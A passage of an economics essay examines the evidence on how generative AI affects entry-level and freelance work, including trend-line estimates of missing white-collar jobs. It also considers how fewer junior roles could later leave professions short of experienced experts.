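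Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured an effect of AI. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Still, Dominski and colleagues measured exposure differently, and their results point in the same direction.

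The US Census Bureau's working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) compares college majors and finds that initial employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. In the ADP data, base pay hardly changed. These findings are compatible, because a graduate who works in a shop after failing to become an analyst lowers graduates' average earnings without changing any analyst's salary.

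The largest estimate covers all office work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, published the estimate in November 2026 with RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo.

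The 1.5 million figure is a shortfall from a trend line, so it depends on the years used to draw the line. It includes every cause of the shortfall, and the researchers suggest that higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom may be among them. It also counts typists and executives together, which makes it nearly useless for telling whether judgement is in demand. A smaller finding is more informative. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

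Freelance work might show changes sooner, because clients decide for each project whether to pay a person. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork published in November 2026, reports that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that projects involving AI are larger. Both companies have an interest in the result, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money when clients hire people.

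*Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (MakhanaMornings, 2026) reports that AI-related postings had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same line of work and the same month, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts for AI-related work involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. These are correlations, and clients may attach AI to projects that were going to be big anyway. The price comparison also leaves out work that clients no longer post because they do it with ChatGPT.

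If human judgement were becoming scarce and valuable, clients who use AI would probably pay noticeably more for an hour of it. A 1.5% difference in posted rates is little evidence of that, though these rates are only clients' opening offers.

Independent research on freelancers is less encouraging. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in more exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after new AI software came out in 2022, and that experienced freelancers did especially badly. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a later study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers up to early 2026, which suggests that clients are coming to see highly skilled workers and less experienced workers who use AI as more interchangeable.

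Experience, then, seems to protect employees but to have lost some of its value for freelancers, perhaps because the two sell different things. A freelance illustrator delivers a finished picture, which the client judges. An experienced employee also knows things about the company that no brief contains, and often does the judging. This would mean that skill at producing work has become cheaper while familiarity with a particular situation has not, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

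Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues for using the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Caring is part of some of these jobs, so they would stay valuable even if judging employed few people.

### Where would new experts come from?

The people at the top of Garicano's hierarchy usually started at the bottom, which matters more as machines take over the lower levels. Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) point out in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI* that junior staff used to produce analysis and, by getting it wrong and hearing why, learn to judge it. AI can now supply the analysis without giving anyone that training.

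In one example, a student uses AI to assess a vaccination strategy. The report is clear and logical but wrong because it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, intermittent electricity and public distrust. Someone who had worked under those conditions would probably have seen the problem at once. The student could not, but might have learned to by seeing the project fail firsthand.

Employers seem to want experienced staff without providing the experience themselves. NPower (2026), an American organisation that prepares people for technology jobs, found with the Burning Glass Institute that employers were asking for two to three years of experience in early-career staff. AI is taking over tasks that used to provide this experience, such as answering helpdesk tickets, testing software and basic coding. Each employer has a reason not to train juniors. A junior's output used to cover much of the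 cost of training, but when a machine produces that output for a few dollars, training becomes a pure expense, which the employer loses if the trainee leaves for a competitor.

A shortage of experts caused by hiring fewer juniors would take years to appear. Suppose a profession needs 1,000 experienced people who each work for 25 years, so it must replace 40 a year. If half of all juniors stay long enough to become experienced, it must hire 80 a year. If employers hire only 60, the profession eventually gains 30 experts a year instead of 40. The shortage begins when the missing juniors would have become experienced, perhaps ten years later, and then grows by about ten people a year. Payroll data from 2026 can show the fall in hiring but not yet the shortage.

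There may never be a shortage of experts. With 30 new experts a year, the profession would eventually settle at 750 people, which is enough if machines reduce the need for experts by a quarter. By the hierarchy arithmetic, the need could fall much further. The training problem is therefore serious only if judgement remains in demand, as most advice to cultivate it assumes. Someone who expects machines to acquire judgement soon has little reason to worry about a lack of human judges.

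Tacit knowledge is easier to copy between machines than to pass between people, however clever the machines are. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish people's tacit knowledge from that of machines, which is stored in a model's weights. A company can copy the weights in moments, without anyone understanding or explaining what is in them. Each human expert has to learn separately, usually from another expert. In 1985, for example, engineers at Matsushita, a Japanese electronics company, tried to build a machine that kneaded dough as well as a baker. They compared X-rays of dough kneaded by the machine and by a baker, and learned nothing useful. The breakthrough came when one of them, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with a hotel's head baker and noticed how he twisted the dough as he stretched it.

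AI might also make learning quicker. The Burning Glass Institute's *How GenAI Could Change The Value of Expertise* predicts fewer entry-level jobs in fields that take a long time to learn, but also that some specialised jobs will open to more people as AI lowers the technical skill they require. The call-centre novices did better with the tool than they would have without it, but that does not show they learned anything they could use on their own, and someone checking the machine's work needs knowledge that the machine lacks.

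One solution is to keep people practising work that a machine could do. Airlines already do this. An autopilot handles most of a normal flight, but pilots still have to train regularly in simulators in case it fails. An accounting firm could have its trainees prepare tax returns that a program has already finished, then compare the two. The firm would pay for the hours, and a rival could hire the trainee afterwards, so the practice would probably spread only if a professional body required it.
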